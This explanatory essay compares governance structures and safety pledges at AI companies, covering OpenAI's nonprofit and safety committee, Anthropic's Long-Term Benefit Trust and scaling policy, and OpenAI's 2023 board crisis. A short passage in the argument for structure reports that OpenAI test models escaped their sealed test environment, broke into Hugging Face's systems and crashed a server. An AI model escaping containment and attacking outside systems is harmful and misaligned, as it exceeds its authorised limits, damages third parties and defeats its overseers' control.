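# Demanding governance structures of AI companies: safety boards, trusts and nonprofit control

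## How AI companies are governed and what campaigners ask them to change

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determines who runs a company, who can remove those people, and whose interests they must serve. Most US companies are ultimately controlled by their investors and run in their interests. This arrangement is controversial for AI companies because training or releasing a powerful model can harm people who own no shares and have never dealt with the company. Campaigners, state officials, shareholders and some founders have therefore tried to move part of the power over such decisions to a governance body, meaning a board, committee, trust or nonprofit, that neither management nor investors control. The two most developed examples are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, where a nonprofit appoints the directors of the business, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, where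 a trust elects most of the directors.

A structural demand is a request that a company change who holds a certain power, such as the power to appoint directors or stop a release. Judging one requires a little knowledge of company law.

### Who decides what in a US company

By default, shareholders elect a company's board of directors. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who hires the managers who run the company day to day. Explaining why it wanted a different structure, Anthropic said this default ties directors to investors because companies often pay directors partly in shares, and shareholders can elect, remove and sue them. Employees, customers and the public have none of these rights.

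The certificate of incorporation, also called the charter, binds everyone in this chain. It is the company's founding document, and it fixes the classes of shares and the votes each class carries. Changing it ordinarily takes both a board resolution and a shareholder vote, whereas a board can often change the bylaws, the lesser rules beneath it, alone. (The word "charter" has other uses that cause confusion. A board committee has a charter listing its tasks, and the "OpenAI Charter" is a statement of principles with no share classes in it.)

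A company's charter can separate voting power from rights to profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing that November, describes five classes of common stock. Members of the public buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class N shares, mostly held by business partners, have the same economic rights but no vote beyond what the law requires. Employees receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. The trust holds Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The co-founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither Class T nor Class F has any claim on profits. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the design with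 earlier examples of founder control. Such control is familiar, but a trust that elects most of the board is much rarer.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the people or purpose they serve. Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware, where directors of an ordinary company owe this duty to the stockholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the sale of Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if the directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, he said, refusing his offer would have breached their duty because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

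Boards do much of their detailed work through committees, small groups of directors with a defined task such as checking the accounts or setting executive pay. Companies often reserve committee seats for independent directors, who are not employed by the company and have no other ties to it that could bias their judgement. The full board usually decides who counts as independent and can usually dissolve a committee it has created.

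### The public benefit corporation and its balancing duty

Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company, in 2013. The Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2024) requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI Group PBC, which has run OpenAI's business since October 2025.

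The duty is weaker than it sounds. Under the same section of the code, directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of their interest in the public benefit, so someone injured by a model cannot sue the directors for balancing badly. Directors satisfy their duty to stockholders and the company with any decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", a test that few decisions fail.

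A Delaware court first ruled on these duties in July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026). A private PBC that needed money borrowed it from two existing investors, whose stake would grow from about 25% to nearly 85% once they converted their loans into shares. Other stockholders sued the special committee of directors that had negotiated the deal, arguing among other things that it had not properly checked the market for better terms. Under the *Revlon* doctrine, from a 1986 case, directors of an ordinary company who sell control of it must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The judge held that PBC directors must instead balance the three interests, applied the statute's lenient test, and dismissed the claims.

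Simmerman and colleagues, whose law firm also advises Anthropic, rightly take the ruling as good news for PBC boards. But it means a board has little to fear from its investors whether it delays a lucrative model for safety's sake or releases the model after reading and weighing the risk reports. When Anthropic announced its trust, it acknowledged that the PBC form permits directors to weigh the public interest without making them accountable to the public. If campaigners win only PBC status, directors are therefore permitted, but not required, to be careful.

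### Charities that own businesses, and trusts without beneficiaries

A nonprofit corporation has a board but no shareholders, and its directors owe their duty to its mission. It can still own a business. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the equity in OpenAI Group PBC, along with a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Robert Bartlett of Stanford Law School told KPBS (2025) that oversight by a nonprofit with a minority stake is unusual.

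A nonprofit has no shareholders to oversee its board, so the state oversees it instead. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

In a trust, trustees hold property, ordinarily for named beneficiaries who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries, so it has no beneficiary who can sue. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust, and it holds the stock used to elect directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on the trust as the company's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust agreement lets the company enforce the trust, along with groups of stockholders who have held a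 large enough stake for long enough. The agreement does not give members of the public that power.

### The three structural demands

An independent safety committee gives the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release to a few directors who do not work for the company, instead of the chief executive. It does not change who sits on the board or who elects the board. The leading example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release.

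The second demand is for a trust that elects directors. This would transfer the right to fill some or most of the board's seats from shareholders to trustees with no financial stake. The trustees would choose, and could replace, the people who make decisions about models, as the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) does at Anthropic, but would not make those decisions themselves.

Nonprofit control takes more power from investors, because the directors of a charity appoint the whole board and commonly also have the final say over basic changes such as a sale of the company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later proposed to free its business from the nonprofit's oversight, so campaigners asked for the nonprofit to keep this power.

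A company can combine these structures. OpenAI's safety committee is part of the nonprofit's board, so the business's own board cannot dissolve it.

### Who makes the demands, and through which channels

Civil-society coalitions work mostly in public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that regards OpenAI's restructuring as a loss for the public, called on OpenAI in September 2026 to disclose when its safety committee had used its authority, say how much staff and funding the committee has, and name a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. The coalition cannot force OpenAI to do any of this, and it addressed its findings partly to the attorneys general, who have more leverage.

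Former employees can contribute first-hand knowledge of a company. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees sought to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that the nonprofit's control was essential to its mission.

Campaigners have so far achieved the most through attorneys general, who have legal authority over charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of OpenAI's plans in October 2024, working with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. A year later she agreed not to object, on condition that the nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business. Attorneys general have no comparable power over a company that began as an ordinary business, because this authority applies only where there is a charity.

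Shareholders of listed companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. In 2024 Amazon's shareholders rejected a proposal, published by the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024), to create a committee of independent directors on AI with authority to hire its own experts. Amazon had argued that none of its peers had a board committee solely for AI risk, according to ChannelNews' *Amazon Investors Reject More Than A Dozen External Proposals At AGM*. This described the industry fairly, but it was a weak reason for Amazon not to create one. The following year shareholders voted on a milder proposal, for an outside assessment of how Amazon's board oversees AI's human-rights risks. ICCR, a coalition of investors, lists the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, as the sponsor. The proposal received 10.27% of the vote, according to PRI's *Human Rights Impact of AI Deployment at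 AMAZON.COM, INC*.

Shareholders may soon find it harder to put proposals to a vote. A federal regulation, Rule 14a-8, requires companies to print qualifying proposals on the ballot they send to every shareholder. In September, the US securities regulator, the SEC, proposed abolishing the rule and leaving the matter to state law and companies' own documents (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)*, 2026). McRitchie (2026) wrote in *Lobby Day*, an appeal to Congress to oppose the change, that comments closed on 20 November and a final vote could come before the 2027 season of annual meetings. Even with the rule in place, no proposal can win a majority at a company whose founders hold 50.1% of the vote and oppose it. Some investors have tried to act before a company lists. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists letters from October 2026 urging three of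 the banks selling Anthropic's shares to postpone the sale. The listing went ahead in November.

Finally, founders sometimes choose to limit their own control. Anthropic's founders wrote an early version of the trust into the documents for their first major funding round in 2021, though no campaign forced them to. Founders at that stage can require investors to accept a trust, but campaigners facing a mature company cannot. The drawback is that the company also drafts the terms, and Anthropic's board picked the first trustees.

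### Five powers by which to judge a governance body

The strength of an AI company's governance body depends on five powers: to appoint and remove people, to veto decisions, to obtain information, to spend money on its own staff and counsel, and to resist its own abolition. Whether the company calls the body a committee, a trust or a foundation is a poor guide to what it can do.

The power to appoint and remove directors affects every decision a company makes, but slowly and indirectly. Anthropic's trust can appoint and remove four of seven directors. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that the company's prospectus is less clear about who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

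A veto blocks a specific decision immediately. In its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI confirmed that its safety committee can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The business also needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell itself or change its mission. Companies sometimes offer a right to advance notice instead, which is much weaker because it gives trustees time to object but no right to refuse. Morley and colleagues described Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) as receiving notice of certain key actions by the company's board.

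Neither power is much use to people who do not know what the company is doing. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee may attend every board meeting of the business and receives whatever its directors regularly receive. Anthropic's trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The exceptions to such rights, and who applies them, deserve as close a reading as the rights themselves.

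Of the powers a board needs to oversee an AI company, drafters most easily forget money for its own staff and lawyers. Part-time directors cannot test a model or scrutinize a safety report on their own, and if they rely on the company's employees and lawyers, they depend on the people they are meant to check. OpenAI's terms are generous on this point. The business must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision in a dispute. Yet eleven months after the memorandum, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business.

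The last power is the ability to resist abolition, which depends on who can amend the documents that create the body. An ordinary board committee has almost no such power. The OpenAI Foundation has more, because only its own board can decide to give up its special shares, and it must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to any material cut in the shares' rights. Anthropic deliberately allows a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change its trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

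## Choosing between a governance structure and a pledge about behaviour

Most safety concessions by AI companies are behavioural pledges, which transfer none of these five powers. The company promises to do or not do something, but the same people still make the decision. A company's main set of such pledges is its safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and eleven other companies followed, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research institute GovAI. Campaigners rarely have enough leverage to win everything, so they have to choose between demanding a change of structure and demanding a better pledge.

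### The case for structure

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart started from the fact that no contract can cover everything that might happen. If a publisher orders 10,000 copies of a book under a contract that doesn't mention extra copies, and later wants 5,000 more, the owner of the press decides whether to print them. Grossman and Hart called this leftover power the residual right of control. Hart and John Moore extended the idea in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), arguing that whoever controls the assets has more bargaining power when the parties renegotiate.

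A safety framework has more gaps than an ordinary contract because the people who write it are guessing at what future models will do. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructs some of the decisions that came before. OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the models crashed an internal server, which the company patched before resuming its cyber tests on 7 July. A pledge written in 2025 could hardly have covered test models that crash a server, so the outcome depended on who was in charge that week.

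A company may also break a promise that clearly covers the case. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a promise influences other people only if they expect the promiser to be better off keeping it than breaking it. He pointed out that the right to be sued is useful to a company because it makes the company's promises believable. A voluntary safety framework lacks this support because it gives the public no contract to sue on.

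The classic historical case is England, where kings often failed to repay loans on the agreed terms. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and could check how the Crown spent money, so the king could no longer default on his own. Douglass North and Barry Weingast, in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), credited this change with making lenders willing to lend much more. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. However, Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006) that interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades, partly because of wars. Lenders may have taken a long time to trust the new arrangement, and outsiders have reason to be as slow to trust a new safety committee.

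Moving control to a governance body helps only if that body wants something different from the previous holder and learns what is happening in time to act. But in Hart and Moore's model, people invest less when somebody else controls what they have invested in. A company short of money will therefore probably resist a strong trust harder than a company that investors are competing to fund.

### The case for pledges

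A pledge names an act, so outsiders can often check it with a calendar. Anthropic's first policy called for tests of its models every three months. As Anthropic (2026) records in its notes on the policy's revisions, the company admitted in October 2024 that its latest round had finished three days late. This was a trivial breach, and Anthropic argued that the extra days had improved the tests. But a vaguer promise would have produced no admission at all. (Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months.)

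Outsiders find it much harder to observe the work of a governance body. OpenAI's safety committee, the SSC, twice formally requested a delay to a model, and the public learned of this only because the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said so in court in May 2026.

Pledges also depend less on who sits on a board. A pledge's wording stays the same when directors resign or lose interest, unless someone changes it, and employees can hold managers to it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff can anonymously report possible breaches, and the board gets quarterly updates on these reports, but such a channel is of little use unless the policy contains specific rules.

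Pledges can also become law. Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Companies covered by California's SB 53 must now publish a framework and face penalties if they breach it.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Management makes these decisions and the SSC oversees them.

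That version was already looser than its predecessor in some respects. OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). The company could also adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AINews. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to the Critical thresholds.

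In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still the foundation of its approach. Not For Private Gain called the new document a watered-down version of the older one, and worried that OpenAI would take commitments less seriously if they appeared only in the older framework, which has no legal penalties behind it.

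| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Includes models that OpenAI uses only internally | Mostly models released to outsiders; some internal use, where a model might get around oversight |
| Most dangerous level | OpenAI stops further development | No explicit duty to stop development; OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
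| Outside experts | Third parties test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit" their input |
| Internal Safety Advisory Group | Determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards suffice | Makes recommendations |
| Mass manipulation | Not a critical risk | Included, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory |
| Penalties under SB 53 | No | Yes |

"Watered-down" is a fair description on most of these points, but not on manipulation. The document written for regulators covers that risk, which OpenAI had demoted in its voluntary document.

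The hardest test of the older framework came in August 2026, when OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and had put its largest planned run on hold. This is the best evidence in OpenAI's record that a pledge can hold even when keeping it sets the company back. It is not conclusive, because OpenAI had just had to explain the attack on Hugging Face and might have paused without any framework.

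OpenAI did worse on another promise, to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way and that most of the document dated from 2023. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached Critical, and Not For Private Gain noted that the update had still not appeared. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices when it wrote *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September. There was also some doubt about who was left to apply the old framework. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company disputes.

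There is no public record of the SSC objecting or agreeing to any of this. The delays Kolter described in court concerned models, not the text of a policy. Under the newer framework, OpenAI's legal department oversees revisions, and material ones are to be "presented" to the SSC "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring its consent. The committee may have stronger rights under OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general, which gave it a contractual right to approve the business's actions on safety and security. But OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether rewriting a safety framework counts as such an action.

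### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic described its original policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Williams and Freund explain that the promise always had an exception. In 2023 the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival bringing on imminent catastrophe. From October 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections.

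Other changes before 2026 were smaller. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped using tests that its board approved in advance and adopted a more flexible method. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model.

In version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic completely rewrote the policy and dropped the language that implied a pause. It also turned a requirement to protect more advanced models against theft by the most capable states into a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic argued that a developer that stops alone hands the lead to less careful ones. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if every relevant competitor can make a strong case that its own models are safe, but Anthropic judges whether either condition holds. In return, it promised a public Risk Report every three to six months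 and a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. It did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Four revisions followed in five months. In early April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it to. At the end of that month, version 3.2 gave Anthropic's trust, the LTBT, a right to regular briefings and the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The May version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In July Anthropic began requiring disclosure of every redaction in a public report, but it also narrowed guaranteed access to the fully unredacted version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

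Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose such changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT". The trustees cannot refuse. No public record shows whether they supported or opposed dropping the pause. The powers they gained in April may have been a concession in return for the February rewrite, but Anthropic has not said so.

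Williams and Freund initially disliked the rewrite but changed their minds. They thought that Anthropic was unlikely to pause in any case, and that a company that intends to use its exception has an incentive to argue that its models add little risk, even when they add a lot. They concluded that it was better to be honest about the constraint. Their argument is persuasive about this pledge, but it also supports demanding a governance structure, because if a promise lapses once it becomes too burdensome, it matters a great deal who decides when that has happened.

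Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and the model can go ahead. If their case rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are already just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Either body can therefore block the model when the company relies on the excuse that a company under pressure is most likely to use. But the board can amend the policy after consulting the trustees, without needing their approval, so the trust's veto is itself only a pledge.

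### A worked example

Suppose a company has promised to finish certain safety tests before it releases a model. (All the numbers here are invented for illustration.) Releasing early would gain it G = $500 million. If outsiders catch it breaking the promise, it loses L = $2 billion in customers, staff and legal costs. Call the chance of being caught c. A company that cares only about money keeps the pledge when

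c × L > G

Suppose a company would gain $500 million from an early release that breaks its pledge, and would lose $2 billion if caught. If the chance of being caught is 20%, the expected loss is $400 million, so the company breaks the pledge and comes out $100 million ahead on average. If the chance is 30%, the expected loss is $600 million and the company keeps the pledge. Precise pledges work better than vague ones because dates and published test results raise the chance of being caught. But if the early release is worth $5 billion, the company breaks the pledge even when it is certain to be caught.

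Suppose the company also has a committee with a veto, which learns of the planned release in time with probability p and, if it does, blocks the release with probability q. With p = 80% and q = 50%, the committee stops 40% of attempts (p × q). At c = 20%, this reduces the company's average gain from trying from $100 million to $60 million, so a company that loses nothing when blocked will keep trying. If a blocked attempt costs it $200 million, perhaps in delays and departing managers, the average result of trying is 0.6 × $100 million minus 0.4 × $200 million, a loss of $20 million, and the company waits for the tests.

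The veto's one large advantage over the pledge is that the committee still stops 40% of attempts when the prize grows to $5 billion, provided that the larger sum does not make its members more timid. Its weakness is that the two probabilities multiply, so it stops nothing if nobody informs the committee or if the committee never acts. Kolter's two requests suggest that q is above zero at OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack raises more doubt about p, since OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier escapes.

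Companies can also rewrite a promise, which is cheaper than breaking it. A company that openly revises its policy avoids most of L and faces some criticism, which costs it perhaps $50 million. It will therefore revise whenever an early release is worth more than that, however large L is. Anthropic openly rewrote its policy in February. Requiring the committee's consent to revisions makes this somewhat harder. It also solves the problem of information, raising p to 100%, because the company cannot get consent without asking.

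### When to ask for which

A pledge is the better demand when campaigners can describe the act they want, outsiders can see whether it has happened, and it needs to happen soon. Publishing a risk report by a certain date is an example. A pledge is also often the only realistic demand at a company whose founders control the votes and do not want to share them.

A governance structure is better than a pledge for judgements that nobody can write down in advance, such as whether the evidence that a new model behaves well is good enough. It is also the better thing to demand when leverage will soon disappear. The attorneys general had the most leverage over OpenAI just before they agreed not to oppose its restructuring. A right to appoint directors won at such a moment needs less continued pressure afterwards than a pledge does.

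Where a company already has a governance body, or is about to create one, campaigners should usually ask for both and make the body the guardian of the pledge. Part-time directors will find it easier to stop a release because the company has not finished the tests it promised than because they have a bad feeling about the model. In the terms of the example, the pledge raises q. Williams and Freund suggested something similar for Anthropic, a requirement that the board sign off on models above a certain capability level, and thought it would cost the company relatively little. A combined demand might read:

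> The company will not release a model above [threshold] until it has completed [tests] and given the committee the results. No change that removes a safeguard, narrows the range of models covered or extends a deadline takes effect until the committee consents in writing. The company will publish the committee's decision and reasons within 30 days.

This wording should be in a contract or founding document that management and the board cannot change alone, or it will have the same weakness as the LTBT's veto. Companies will object that it makes their policies rigid, but a committee can still agree to sensible loosening, usually with a delay of a few weeks, and management can tighten the policy without asking anyone. Anthropic, for example, had a reasonable case for loosening when it argued that testing every three months led to rushed work.

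## Finding out who can overrule whom: the lesson of OpenAI's board in November 2023

A clause like this gives a committee legal power, meaning that a court should uphold its decision. Practical power is the ability to keep that decision in force after its opponents respond. A body can have a lot of legal power and very little practical power. OpenAI's board was entitled to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. He had his job back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

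### How to check what a body can really do

The first step is to read the charter, the bylaws and any agreements with investors, and list who appoints the oversight body's members, who can remove them, who pays for its work and who supplies its information. If the answer is often the chief executive, the body is weak whatever its formal powers.

The next step is to pick a decision that the body might have to make, such as dismissing the chief executive or holding back a model, and ask who could make it unworkable. The documents are less help with this, because those people may have no vote. Employees can resign, an investor or a supplier of computing power can withdraw support, and another company can hire everyone who leaves. The questions to answer for each are what they would lose by acting, how fast they could act and whether any contract stops them. The answers depend on the decision,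 since engineers who would resign over the dismissal of a popular chief executive may not care much about a month's delay to a model.

### OpenAI's board on paper

In 2023 a charity, OpenAI, Inc., governed everything OpenAI did. It ran the business through a capped-profit company. Investors in that company could earn only a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and any profit beyond that would go to the charity. Microsoft, the largest investor, put in $13 billion over five years, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, but had no seat on the board.

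Three of the board's six members worked for OpenAI: Altman; the president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. These three held no shares in OpenAI, as OpenAI (2023) noted in announcing the dismissal.

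The board had strong control over appointment and removal, because directors chose new directors and neither investors nor employees could vote them out. But Altman was also a director, which was a weakness. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that was more favorable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's. Fortune (2024) reported her account that Altman then lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. Sutskever has testified that he discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it. He had also been considering removing Altman for at least a year, but thought it impossible until several directors left and Altman's friends no longer had an obvious majority on the board.

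The board did much worse on information, which came mostly from management. In late 2022 Altman told the directors that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contentious changes to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it. In May 2024 Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

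The other weakness was that OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and for the computers it used to train and run its models. The directors had no alternative supplier ready.

### The five days

The board voted to remove Altman on Thursday 16 November and announced its decision the next day. It said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors in doing their job, but it gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as president. He quit that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report of three more departures, including the director of research.

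Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning. By Saturday he had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to house OpenAI's staff, according to trial documents described by California Insider. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Sutskever, who disagreed with Toner, recalled her answering that its destruction would be consistent with OpenAI's mission.

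That weekend the directors also held very brief talks about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that the other directors were much keener on the idea than he was, but Toner publicly denied this and also denied arranging the call, as Marketing AI Institute reported. Either way, directors with a settled plan for running the company would hardly have discussed merging with a competitor a day or two after the dismissal.

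On Sunday Murati moved to rehire Altman, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Shear was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman.

On Monday employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. Sutskever also signed, and later said he was trying to save the company from destruction, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026).

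The threat was more credible because Microsoft was prepared to hire every employee and because the employees had money at stake. Investors led by the venture-capital firm Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Nobody can say how many people signed out of loyalty to Altman and how many to protect the sale.

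The board gave in on Tuesday 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board. Altman did not immediately get his seat back. In OpenAI's announcement of his return, he told staff that the company had not lost a single employee or customer.

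Legally, nobody had overruled the directors, who gave up their power themselves. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three could have outvoted him and kept to their decision. Altman later said on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure. California Insider reported that when the remark came up at the trial, he pointed out that the old board had itself fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors.

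### The outside review

The new board set up a committee of Taylor and Summers to investigate. It hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings.

WilmerHale attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust between him and the old board. It found that the board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons, and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease problems within management and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. Taylor told reporters that the directors had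 acted in good faith, according to OODAloop (2024).

The review deserves some weight, particularly where it supports the old board, since the new directors had little reason to flatter their predecessors. But OpenAI never released the full report, and the two men who oversaw it got their seats through the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever, who lost his seat in the same deal, said he had no reason to doubt their independence.

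WilmerHale also concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. But the dispute still had something to do with safety, because some of the information the directors believed Altman had given them inaccurately was about safety reviews. A board cannot oversee safety if it cannot trust what it is told about those reviews, even if every model so far has been harmless.

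After the review, Altman rejoined the board and three new directors were added. OpenAI also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, added board committees and opened an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which could help with the information problem. None of the announced changes would have made it harder for Microsoft to hire the staff.

### What the participants have said since

Much more came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk's lawyers chose their questions to portray Altman as dishonest, but the witnesses were under oath, and several had no obvious wish to help Musk.

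Sutskever confirmed that he had gathered evidence for the board of what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying" (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Sutskever's document ran to 52 pages. Murati said that Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She also testified that he had told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Altman denied being dishonest.

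The testimony was also unflattering to the directors. Sutskever admitted in a deposition that most or all of the screenshots in his document had come from Murati. He had not checked her accounts with the other executives they concerned because it "didn't occur" to him, and he knew of no discussion among the directors about doing so. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal.

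Murati was both the board's main source and its chosen successor to Altman, but she did not defend the decision to dismiss him. Toner testified that Murati had told the directors she would not serve as interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the dismissal, and that she showed no interest in telling her team how much her own complaints had contributed to it. In testimony quoted by The Verge Today (2026), Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati defended her actions in June 2026, saying that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back. But she still argues that AI has too few structural checks, according to *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026).

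Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors about their reasons, and called the affair "amateur city". He wanted to keep OpenAI's people from going to Google, to Musk or to a start-up of their own. He also thought someone on the board should have called him beforehand, because he ran OpenAI's largest investor.

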